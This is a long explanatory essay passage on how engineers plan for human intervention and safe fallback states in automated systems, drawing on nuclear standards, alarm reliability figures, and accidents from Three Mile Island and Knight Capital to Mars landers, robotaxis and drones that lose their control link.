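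The American counterpart is ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard that designers use to work out the minimum time to allow for an operator's action. The American Nuclear Society published an earlier edition as *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994). The drafters of an early version conceded that they lacked an adequate database to support it. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, objected to relying on the standard because the committee could not review its technical basis, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time limits for manual actions.

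Some plant owners relied on operators more than the NRC thought justified. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed a procedure for switching the source of emergency cooling water. The new version gave operators less time, 11.3 minutes for the whole job. The company had tested crews against this limit, but its simulator could not reproduce the failure of a key valve, the case that would leave them the least time. Its analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes.

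### What a response to an alarm is worth

In layer-of-protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often a fault would start an accident, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. A person who answers an alarm can be one of those safeguards. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable.

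In the hot-water tank example, the thermostat sticks on once in 20 years, and with a cut-out that nobody has tested for 15 years, the water overheats about once in 270 years. If the owner replaces the cut-out with an alarm on her phone and a neighbour who has a key, and the neighbour fails one time in ten, the water overheats about once in 200 years. The neighbour then protects the tank nearly as well as the untested cut-out. With both the cut-out and the neighbour, the water overheats about once in 2,700 years, if the alarm and the cut-out share no parts.

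If a company wants to claim that an alarm and its operator reduce risk more than tenfold, it has to meet a stricter standard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* then treats the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies count no risk reduction from alarms, while others count a hundredfold reduction.

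Regulators have also made different assumptions about how often people fail. NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail 1 time in 100 during the stressful early period and 1 time in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail 1 time in 10,000. The early failure rate is a tenth of the HSE's typical one, though the two agencies had different plants and operators in mind. The NRC used its figures in 1982 to estimate the benefit of automating more operator actions. It eventually closed the matter without new requirements because it concluded that better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

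Bridges (2017), a process-safety consultant, argues for relying on people in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, noting that a person can recognize a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But he says the operator should need at most half of the available time, and should have more than 5 minutes if the whole job can be done from the control room, or more than 10 if it means going out into the plant. The operator must also be out of danger by the end. An operator whose own mistake started the fault does not count as a safeguard against it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a bad instruction, may still be present.

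### Timelines of four accidents

These rules describe what designers expect from people. The accidents below show what people did when a machine went wrong and they had some power to stop it.

| Accident | Fault begins | When people noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | A relief valve fails to close, 13 seconds into the accident | A different fault at 8 minutes, the open valve at about 2 hours 20 minutes | The crew shut another valve on the same pipe |
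| Patriot batteries, 23 March and 2 April 2003 | A computer mistakes an allied jet for a missile; ten days later, another battery shoots at an allied jet while reacting to a false missile track | After each aircraft was hit | Commanders restricted firing |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | A large selling program starts at 14:32, and prices plunge from about 14:41 | Within minutes, without knowing the cause | An automatic five-second pause in the futures market at 14:45:28 |
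| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software starts trading when the market opens at 9:30 | At the opening, though warning e-mails had begun at 8:01 | Staff stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |

### Three Mile Island

The accident in Pennsylvania began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to release excess pressure. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

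When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving electric power. They also faced more than a hundred alarms. Eight minutes into the accident, one of them found that two other valves were closed, blocking the emergency feedwater, and opened them. The delay in opening them had little effect on the outcome.

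By then the operators had already cut back the emergency cooling, because a gauge reading made them think the reactor system was too full of water. They saw high temperatures in the pipe behind the relief valve but attributed them to a known small leak. At about 2 hours 20 minutes, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the crew shut a second valve on the same pipe. They did not restore strong cooling for almost another hour, and about half of the core melted.

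The crew had far more than 30 minutes, so the accident shows that time alone is not enough. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. ONR's rule against overriding a correctly working safety system addresses that mistake more directly than a longer planning time does. ONR's 30 minutes also start when the operators receive an indication that they need to act, so they help little if the indication is misleading.

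The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators found the fault after about 20 minutes. The time taken to correct the same fault can therefore vary a lot, although the Davis-Besse crew had more margin because their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power.

A crew can also notice a fault almost at once and then lose control. Scharre describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally, the pilots had identified the loss of airspeed readings. They then made a series of errors that put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

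### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to base when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had only seconds to decide, and fired. Both airmen in the Tornado died.

Ten days later, another unit reacted to a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by several radars interfering with one another. According to published accounts, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. They were in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready and hit an American F/A-18 fighter, killing its pilot.

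The two friendly aircraft accounted for 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements in that war, or 18 per cent. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. These rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticized the system's largely automatic operation and found that the crews had been trained to trust the software.

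The people in charge of both batteries did not prevent either first shot, but commanders limited further losses by tightening the rules on firing. After the second loss, Patriots shot down no more allied aircraft in that war. People served here as the fail-safe that Scharre describes, but the second loss shows that restrictions aimed at one fault may not prevent another.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, on the S&P 500 index. The value of these contracts rises and falls with the index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

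That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If the traders' reselling doubles the volume, it tries to sell 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

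The program did what its users had told it to do, as Wiener's bottle factory did. The main US share indexes fell by about 9 per cent from the previous day's close before recovering. At 14:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover.

The pause did not protect the stock market straight away. Like the furnace switches that let the candles melt, the limit acted only on the quantity it measured. Many firms' trading systems had shut down or withdrawn their offers, and for the next 15 minutes some shares traded for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

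The five-second pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash. The official report took nearly five months, and people have argued ever since about how much the selling program contributed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he did not intend to carry out, partly on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though it is unclear how much of the blame he deserves.

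### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the broker's failure in detail.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg.

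On 1 August, customer orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, although it took the loss only as it got rid of the shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy.

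Knight had several chances to notice. From 8:01 its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to "Power Peg disabled", but the messages were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to orders, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high.

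Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect the system, and it kept trading while they looked for the cause, although they could have disconnected it without knowing the cause.

The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would block orders. The final positions totaled about 6.65 billion dollars, or about 2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. If they grew evenly, the account passed its limit in under a second. That limit may have been too tight for ordinary business, since the account also held other trades. A limit of 100 million dollars would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, and at the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about 7 million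 dollars.

### Why delay does more harm in some systems

After studying the Three Mile Island accident, the American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and must happen in a fixed order, with little slack in time, supplies or equipment.

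A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class next week. At Knight, each order led to the next within a fraction of a second, and nothing between the server and the exchange could hold the orders back while someone decided what to do. In a tightly coupled system, harm starts soon and builds up quickly, so each minute a person delays allows more damage.

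Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled would have occasional serious accidents whatever their owners did, and he called these accidents normal. Scharre applies the idea to autonomous weapons and concludes that better design and testing can reduce the risk but not remove it. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People on the spot need to be able to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires immediate responses decided in advance. Knight's staff needed a response decided in advance, but they improvised.

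Perrow's theory is hard to test because people tend to judge how complex or tightly coupled a system was after it has failed. Three Mile Island fits the theory only partly, since its operators had two hours in which a simple action would have saved most of the core, and they failed mainly because of the plant's complexity. Some researchers also cite aircraft carriers, whose crews run complex, fast operations with few serious accidents, as evidence that good organisation can do more than Perrow allowed. His distinction between complexity and tight coupling is still useful here because the remedies differ. Extra time helps when events move too fast for the crew, but a crew that misunderstands the plant needs better information, such as a direct measurement of what a valve is doing.

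### Limits that do not wait for an explanation

Markets now use several mechanisms, some triggered by prices, that stop trading before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Soon after the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule that replaced this in 2013 keeps trades within a moving band, which for large companies is generally 5 per cent either side of the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules, dating from the 1987 crash, stop the whole US market. It now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and closes for the day at 20 per cent.

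Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out the value of funds that hold many shares. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5 per cent and a full closure when it fell 7 per cent. The rules closed the market on two of the first four trading days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the next halt. The authorities suspended the rules that week.

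Other devices check orders before they leave the broker. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

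Knight was already subject to this rule when its software failed, and its 12 million dollar settlement was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Most of Knight's checks on orders came before the faulty part of the system, so the 212 customer orders passed them because nothing was wrong with those orders. A check has to come after the last component that can go wrong. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether other faults could send bad orders.

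Kill switches cancel a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. American exchanges offered more of them after Knight's collapse, and the European Union has required trading firms to have one since January 2018. Some trigger automatically at a preset exposure, but others need a person to press them. That person has to notice that something is badly wrong and be willing to stop the firm's trading, but does not have to find the cause. A firm can make the decision easier by setting in advance the loss at which staff must press the switch.

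### What the delays mean for each view

Two of the accidents bear out Wiener's warning about stop buttons. Knight's staff could disconnect their system, and the operators at Three Mile Island could shut the second valve from the control room, but neither group acted in time. People did eventually end the fault in both cases, which is a reason to keep them involved. The evidence supports requiring a person only if the time they need to correct a fault has been measured and is shorter than the time to harm, and if they can see signs of the fault that don't depend on the failed part.

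Engineers who rely on fixed limits can point to the five-second pause, which worked without anyone having to understand what was happening, and to Knight, which would have avoided losses with a connected limit. Limits work less well when a single action does the harm. A cap on how many missiles a battery may fire would not have saved the Tornado, because the first shot destroyed it. Such a weapon needs a reliable way to identify its target before it fires, or restrictions on where and when it may fire.

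The handling of the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island and the repair at Knight are good evidence for the view that intervention often does harm. In both cases, people acted on a mistaken diagnosis. Simple actions that needed little diagnosis, such as leaving the cooling on or disconnecting the server, would have worked well. This is a reason to limit what people may do in the first minutes rather than remove them altogether, and ONR already requires something close to such a limit.

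These accidents cannot show how often people fail to act in time, because a fault that an operator corrects in time rarely leads to a public report. The Patriot figures include the successes, but they still leave the failure rate very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

To know whether people will act in time, a system's owner would have to measure how often they take longer to notice and correct a problem than it takes to cause harm. An average response time is not enough, because a crew that usually takes 10 minutes but occasionally takes two hours may still lose the plant. Bridges recommends running drills to measure response times, possibly one per operator per alarm each year, and wants data showing that the chance of failing to respond in time is below 1 in 10.

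The number of drills needed to show that people respond reliably helps explain why engineers give them so little credit. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10, a plant needs 29 drills in a row without a failure. For 1 in 100, it needs 299. If 20 operators each do one drill a year for a given alarm, the 29 drills take about a year and a half and the 299 take about 15 years, by which time many of the operators would have changed.

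Drills also tend to overstate how well operators perform, because operators usually know that a test is coming and which faults the simulator can reproduce. A fairer measurement would introduce faults without warning during ordinary shifts, include misleading instruments, and record every real alarm, including those that people handled well. It would test the same faults with the automatic limit alone, the person alone and both together, and count needless shutdowns as well as missed faults. If people with good instruments failed only about once in 1,000 unannounced faults, the strict view would be well supported for that system. If they failed once in 10, an owner who relied on the person alone would be accepting a serious accident for every ten faults.

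## Whether there is a safe state when nobody answers

Even well-trained people sometimes fail to respond, and a machine that has lost its radio link cannot reach anyone. Designers have to decide beforehand what the machine will do when no answer comes, and they usually make it stop. Stopping is safe for a heater in mild weather, since the house only gets slightly cool, but an aircraft that stops in flight will fall. Some machines have a safe state only at certain times and in certain places.

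A fail-safe system goes to its safe state after a fault and stays there. Railway brakes are the standard example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so they come on if a hose bursts and the pressure drops. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, perhaps less well, because stopping would do harm.

A fail-safe design protects against a particular hazard, and its response may be wrong for another. Brakes that stop a train prevent a runaway but can trap passengers if the train is on fire in a tunnel. In Baku in 1995, a burning metro train stopped between stations and nearly 300 people died. The valves that closed at Fukushima's Unit 1 are another example.

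A thermostat that loses contact with its temperature sensor has the same problem. It could switch the furnace off, which is harmless in May but not in a long frost. In the house from the earlier example, a crude fail-operational thermostat could instead run the 10-kilowatt furnace for 20 minutes in every hour. That averages 3.3 kilowatts, enough to keep the house about 17 degrees warmer than the air outside. The house would settle at about 7°C when it was −10°C outdoors, and at 27°C when it was 10°C outdoors. The owner would be uncomfortable enough to notice the fault, but nothing would freeze or melt. At −20°C the house would still reach freezing point, but after about 78 hours instead of 28, which leaves more time for someone to come.

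### Carrying on until stopping is safe

An airliner's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away. Regulators therefore limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport, measured in flying time on one engine. A common limit is 180 minutes, and to qualify for it, the engine type must average no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours. At that rate, if one engine stops at the point farthest from an airport, the chance that the other also stops in the next three hours is about 1 in 17,000.

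That figure assumes the engines fail for separate reasons. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew did not recognise the leak and opened a valve that fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one, so both engines stopped. The pilots glided for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived.

When an aircraft lands automatically in thick fog, the pilot cannot see the runway and has no time to take over if the autopilot fails a few metres above it. These aircraft carry two or more autopilot channels that check one another. With three, the two that agree outvote the third and complete the landing. Suppose each channel fails in one landing in 10,000. If the failures are independent, at least two channels fail in about 3 landings in 100 million. But if 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that all three share,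 such as a software flaw, all three fail in one landing in a million, about 30 times as often. Adding a fourth identical channel would barely reduce that rate.

### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. When Mars is 14 light-minutes away, a correction from Earth arrives at least 28 minutes after the fault, even if the controller responds instantly. Spacecraft therefore have to handle faults on their own, including when people are on board. NASA's safety requirement *HR-39* requires crewed spacecraft to be able to put themselves in a safe condition without help from the ground or the crew, because the crew may be incapacitated.

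Engineers make systems able to handle faults without human help partly by using timers that run out when an expected signal stops. A watchdog timer counts down from a preset time, say two seconds, on hardware separate from the main processor. The software resets the count each time it completes its round of tasks. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer, which often clears the fault.

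In July 1997, a few days after landing on Mars, NASA's Mars Pathfinder began restarting itself. A low-priority program sometimes held a shared resource that an urgent program needed. When this made the urgent program miss its deadline, an automatic check restarted the computer. Each restart ended the lander's work for the day. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the lander on Earth and sent up a correction. The restarts kept the lander in a state that allowed this repair.

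A spacecraft's command-loss timer counts down from a set value, often several days, and restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the software treats the spacecraft's receiving equipment as broken and tries alternatives, such as the backup receiver or another antenna, until a command gets through.

The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or the controllers have sent nothing. In April 1978 the controllers of Voyager 2, a NASA probe on its way to Jupiter, mistakenly let a week pass without sending a command. The timer ran out and switched the probe to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty and could barely pick up their signals. When the software later switched back, the main receiver worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently. A week later the timer switched to the backup again, and the controllers learned to work around its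 fault. Controllers still use that receiver. The first switch was needless, but without the timer the probe would have been stuck with a dead receiver.

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually goes into safe mode, which has roughly these steps:

1. It cancels the sequence of commands that it was carrying out.
2. It switches off its instruments and anything else it can do without.
3. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun.
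4. It switches to a slow, robust form of radio contact that needs less precise pointing.
5. It waits for instructions.

A safe standby mode works well between planets, where a craft with power, warmth and a radio link can coast for weeks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander entered such a mode on 9 October 1999, on its way to Mars, because its attitude control software had interacted badly with the commands it was running. Controllers restored normal operations within a day, according to SpaceNews.

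The same lander also shows how a fallback can be useless without anyone knowing. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory after the lander was lost that December, describes two errors in the lander's command-loss timer. After touchdown, the software would start the countdown only if a command had been received since landing, so the countdown would never start if the receiver had failed on the way down. The software also reset the timer to its full 24 hours whenever the lander woke from sleep. The lander was never awake for 24 hours at a stretch, so the timer could never run out.

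Either error would have stopped the lander from switching receivers when it needed to. The engineers had tested the transition from descent to surface operations several times, but after each simulated landing they sent a command, which a lander with a failed receiver could not have received.

The lander had another way to recover. If no command had changed its plans a few days after landing, a stored sequence would switch to the backup receiver at a fixed time, whether or not the timer had run out. But if the lander went into safe mode after that sequence started and before the switch, safe mode would cancel the sequence. The reviewers thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed during the descent, so these errors probably did not cause the loss.

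### Two landings on Mars

A craft landing on Mars cannot go into safe mode. It enters the atmosphere at more than 20,000 kilometres per hour and reaches the ground five or six minutes later. If it cancelled its sequence and waited for instructions, it would crash. The craft has to carry on through faults, using its best estimate of its height and speed.

Mars Polar Lander's descent engines had no setting that was safe throughout the landing. The lander would fall if they stopped too early, and it could tip over if they ran for more than about 50 milliseconds after the first leg touched the ground. The designers therefore put a magnetic sensor in each of the three legs and had the software cut the engines as soon as any one sensor detected touchdown.

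JPL's reviewers reconstructed what probably happened on 3 December 1999:

- At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt made some of the sensors give a false touchdown signal for a few hundredths of a second.
- The software read each sensor 100 times a second. Two positive readings in a row set a marker which recorded that the leg had touched down.
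- At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The jolt had ended about a minute earlier, so every sensor passed.
- From that height the software was allowed to act on the markers. A marker from the jolt was still set, because the program lacked a line to clear it, and the software cut the engines.

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres per hour.

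The readings are 10 milliseconds apart, so a false signal shorter than that never covers two of them, and one lasting 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those lengths, it depends on when the signal starts, and a 16-millisecond signal sets the marker about 60 per cent of the time. When engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister lander at temperatures like those on Mars, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, and either would have shut down the engines.

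The designers had let a signal from any one leg cut the engines, so that a broken sensor or a landing on a slope would not leave them running. This made a false touchdown reading more likely. Requiring signals from two legs would have helped less than it seems, since the same jolt shook all three. In one of the two tests, a second leg also gave a signal, which lasted 16 milliseconds.

Engineers could have found the flaw in June 1998, when they unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a wiring error kept the sensors from registering anything. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check the sensors, but did not unfold the legs again. The flaw was discovered after the lander was lost, when an engineer testing the sister lander pressed a touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines still received the command to stop.

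The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this account. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the review board found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but could not rule out other causes.

Schiaparelli, a test lander from the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on 19 October 2016 after a different false signal. A sensor that measured how fast the craft was turning reached its maximum reading just after the parachute opened. It stayed there for about a second, longer than expected, according to an ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes. The software added up the readings to work out which way the craft was pointing, so one second of wrong readings left a large, lasting error in that estimate.

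The radar measured distance along its beam, and the software converted the distance into height by allowing for the craft's tilt:

height = distance × cos(tilt).

If the estimated tilt is more than 90 degrees, its cosine is negative, and so is the computed height. For example, a true distance of 4 kilometres and an estimated tilt of 120 degrees give a height of minus 2 kilometres. Schiaparelli's radar was working, but the computed height was below ground level.

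The software then released the parachute, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and started the equipment meant for the surface. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the craft's true height as about 3.7 kilometres and its speed at impact as 540 kilometres per hour.

A watchdog timer would not have helped either lander, because both computers were running normally. They needed a check that their results were physically possible. A craft that was several kilometres up a moment ago cannot be underground, so software could have rejected that result and carried on from the last believable one. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought the craft could still have landed safely if it had had other checks. But Mars Polar Lander did check for sensors that were stuck on, and the success of that check in earlier tests had given the engineers some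 confidence that the landing software worked.

### Driverless cars that stop

A driverless car looks much easier, since it can stop within seconds. J3016, the standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels, calls the car's fallback a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, but a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, has to reach this condition by itself.

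The word "minimal" is deliberate, because a stopped car can still be dangerous. A following driver at 110 kilometres per hour needs roughly 110 metres to stop, so a car that halts just round a bend on a motorway may cause a crash. The hard shoulder is usually better, but a car needs working sensors and steering to get there, so a worse fault leaves it fewer places to stop.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to get out of traffic. The car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

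A camera on the car's side had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her as a person. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known of the impact and checked before driving on. The dragging lasted only a few seconds, so a remote employee could not realistically have prevented it.

The car had already stopped, then moved off to reach a place that would normally be safer. The designers chose this response because pulling over is sensible after a light knock on the door, but the car first had to identify what kind of collision it had been in. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after some kinds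 of collision. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example when a car has stopped on a level crossing.

Stopping can also be right for each car and still cause harm when many cars stop at once. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo robotaxis stalled in the streets and blocked traffic. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

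Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they go. The requests go to "fleet response" agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the San Francisco outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. The 7,000 figure is Waymo's own count of successful crossings, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that stalled.

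While a car waits for confirmation, the agent is in the loop, so the car stays where it is until it gets an answer. This caused trouble here because the agents couldn't keep up with the requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send ten a minute, and hardly any car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an agent.

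The real situation may have been worse than this sum suggests. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately. The power cut also made the cars more dependent on staff just as the phone networks were failing. This was a common-cause failure, because all the cars relied on the same remote help.

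Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It also began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars then send fewer requests, they will be making some decisions that they used to refer to a person. This seems reasonable at a junction where the traffic lights are out, since other drivers also slow down and take turns. The update does not settle what a parked fleet should do in an earthquake or a large fire, when hundreds of stopped cars could be in the way, as Axios warns. J3016's definition covers only the risk of a crash, so it leaves out the risk that a stopped car blocks a fire engine.

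### Weapons that lose their link

An armed drone that loses contact with its controllers has to follow a rule they chose earlier. Scharre sorts these rules into three groups.

| Rule | Targets that a person had already approved | Defending itself | New targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | May attack | Only by jamming or other non-lethal means | May not attack |
| Fail-dangerous | May attack | May use limited, proportionate lethal force | May not attack |
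| Fail-deadly | May attack | May use lethal force | May attack |

"Fail-safe" has a weaker meaning here than for a train. A drone under this rule may still destroy targets that someone approved before the link failed, much as a cruise missile does. People still choose the targets, but their approval may go out of date. If civilians move into an approved building after the link fails, nobody can call off the attack.

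Scharre thinks a fail-dangerous rule might be justified for drones that must survive near an enemy, because the force it allows is limited. He is less convinced that militaries need fail-deadly weapons for offensive missions, because he expects short-range radio links to often survive jamming. But he accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less overall risk to one's own side. A ship's defensive gun that stopped firing whenever its control link failed would leave the crew exposed during an attack.

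Weapons differ from spacecraft and robotaxis because an enemy can cut off contact on purpose. Jamming a fail-safe drone stops it from attacking anything new, so the worst result is usually a failed mission. A fail-deadly drone can still attack when jammed, and nobody can restrain it, perhaps during a crisis in which neither side has yet decided to fight. Both rules give the enemy some control over the drone.

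Scharre thinks cutting the link to keep hackers out is a bad trade-off, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and the owners would lose their means of regaining control.

Even a weapon that isn't firing can be a serious problem if it no longer responds to commands. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog that everyone must avoid. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it left Afghan airspace. The Reaper is supposed to fly a preset route when it loses its link, but this one did not come back. The Air Force could shoot it down only because another aircraft was close enough, which it could not count on over enemy territory.

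### What a designer has to show

A designer who relies on a safe state has to show that it will last until help arrives, in every place and season in which the machine may stop. For the house with the failed sensor, that means comparing 78 hours with the longest winter weekend. For a robotaxi, it means deciding which junctions, tunnels, level crossings and fire-station exits the car has to leave before it stops. If many of the machines will be in use, the designer also has to calculate what happens when they all stop at once and call the same staff.

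The designer also has to show that the machine will recognise when it needs the fallback, and that reaching it does no harm. Cruise's software failed on both counts. Switching to the fallback needlessly can also cause problems, as Voyager's controllers found when such a switch left them using a faulty receiver.

Tests have to include the fault itself. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) concluded from the lander's timer that engineers should test the switch to backup equipment in every phase of the mission, assuming a failure in either set. They also have to repeat a test after changing the hardware or finding an error in the test, which the lander's team did not do for the legs. By the same arithmetic as for operators' drills, a designer needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a fallback fails less than once in 1,000 times. Few projects can run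 that many trials outside a simulator, and a simulator reproduces only the faults that its makers thought of.

HR-39's guidance calls for tests that run all the safety-critical code. This is a demanding standard, but running every line of a program does not reveal that a necessary line is missing. Mars Polar Lander's engineers could have run all their landing software and still missed the false touchdown, unless one of the tests had included a short false signal high above the ground. An engineer who knew the sensors might have suggested such a test, but the engineer responsible for them had not attended the software reviews.

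If the machine has no safe state, the designer has to show that it will keep working through any single fault, and through the likely combinations, until it reaches a place where it can stop. Engineers have good evidence for this much stronger claim mainly in aircraft, where the same few designs have flown for millions of hours. There is no comparable evidence for landers, since each new design may fly only once or twice, but they endanger only themselves. If such evidence is missing and a failure would hurt other people, it seems right to follow Bainbridge's advice for fast processes without a reliable automatic response and not build the machine.

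## Whether behaviour can be known before the machine is left alone

People can know in two ways how a machine will behave once they leave it alone. They can understand the mechanism, as the owner of a bimetal thermostat does, or they can run it many times and count the failures. Hardly anyone can trace everything a large program might do, so software engineers depend heavily on counting failures.

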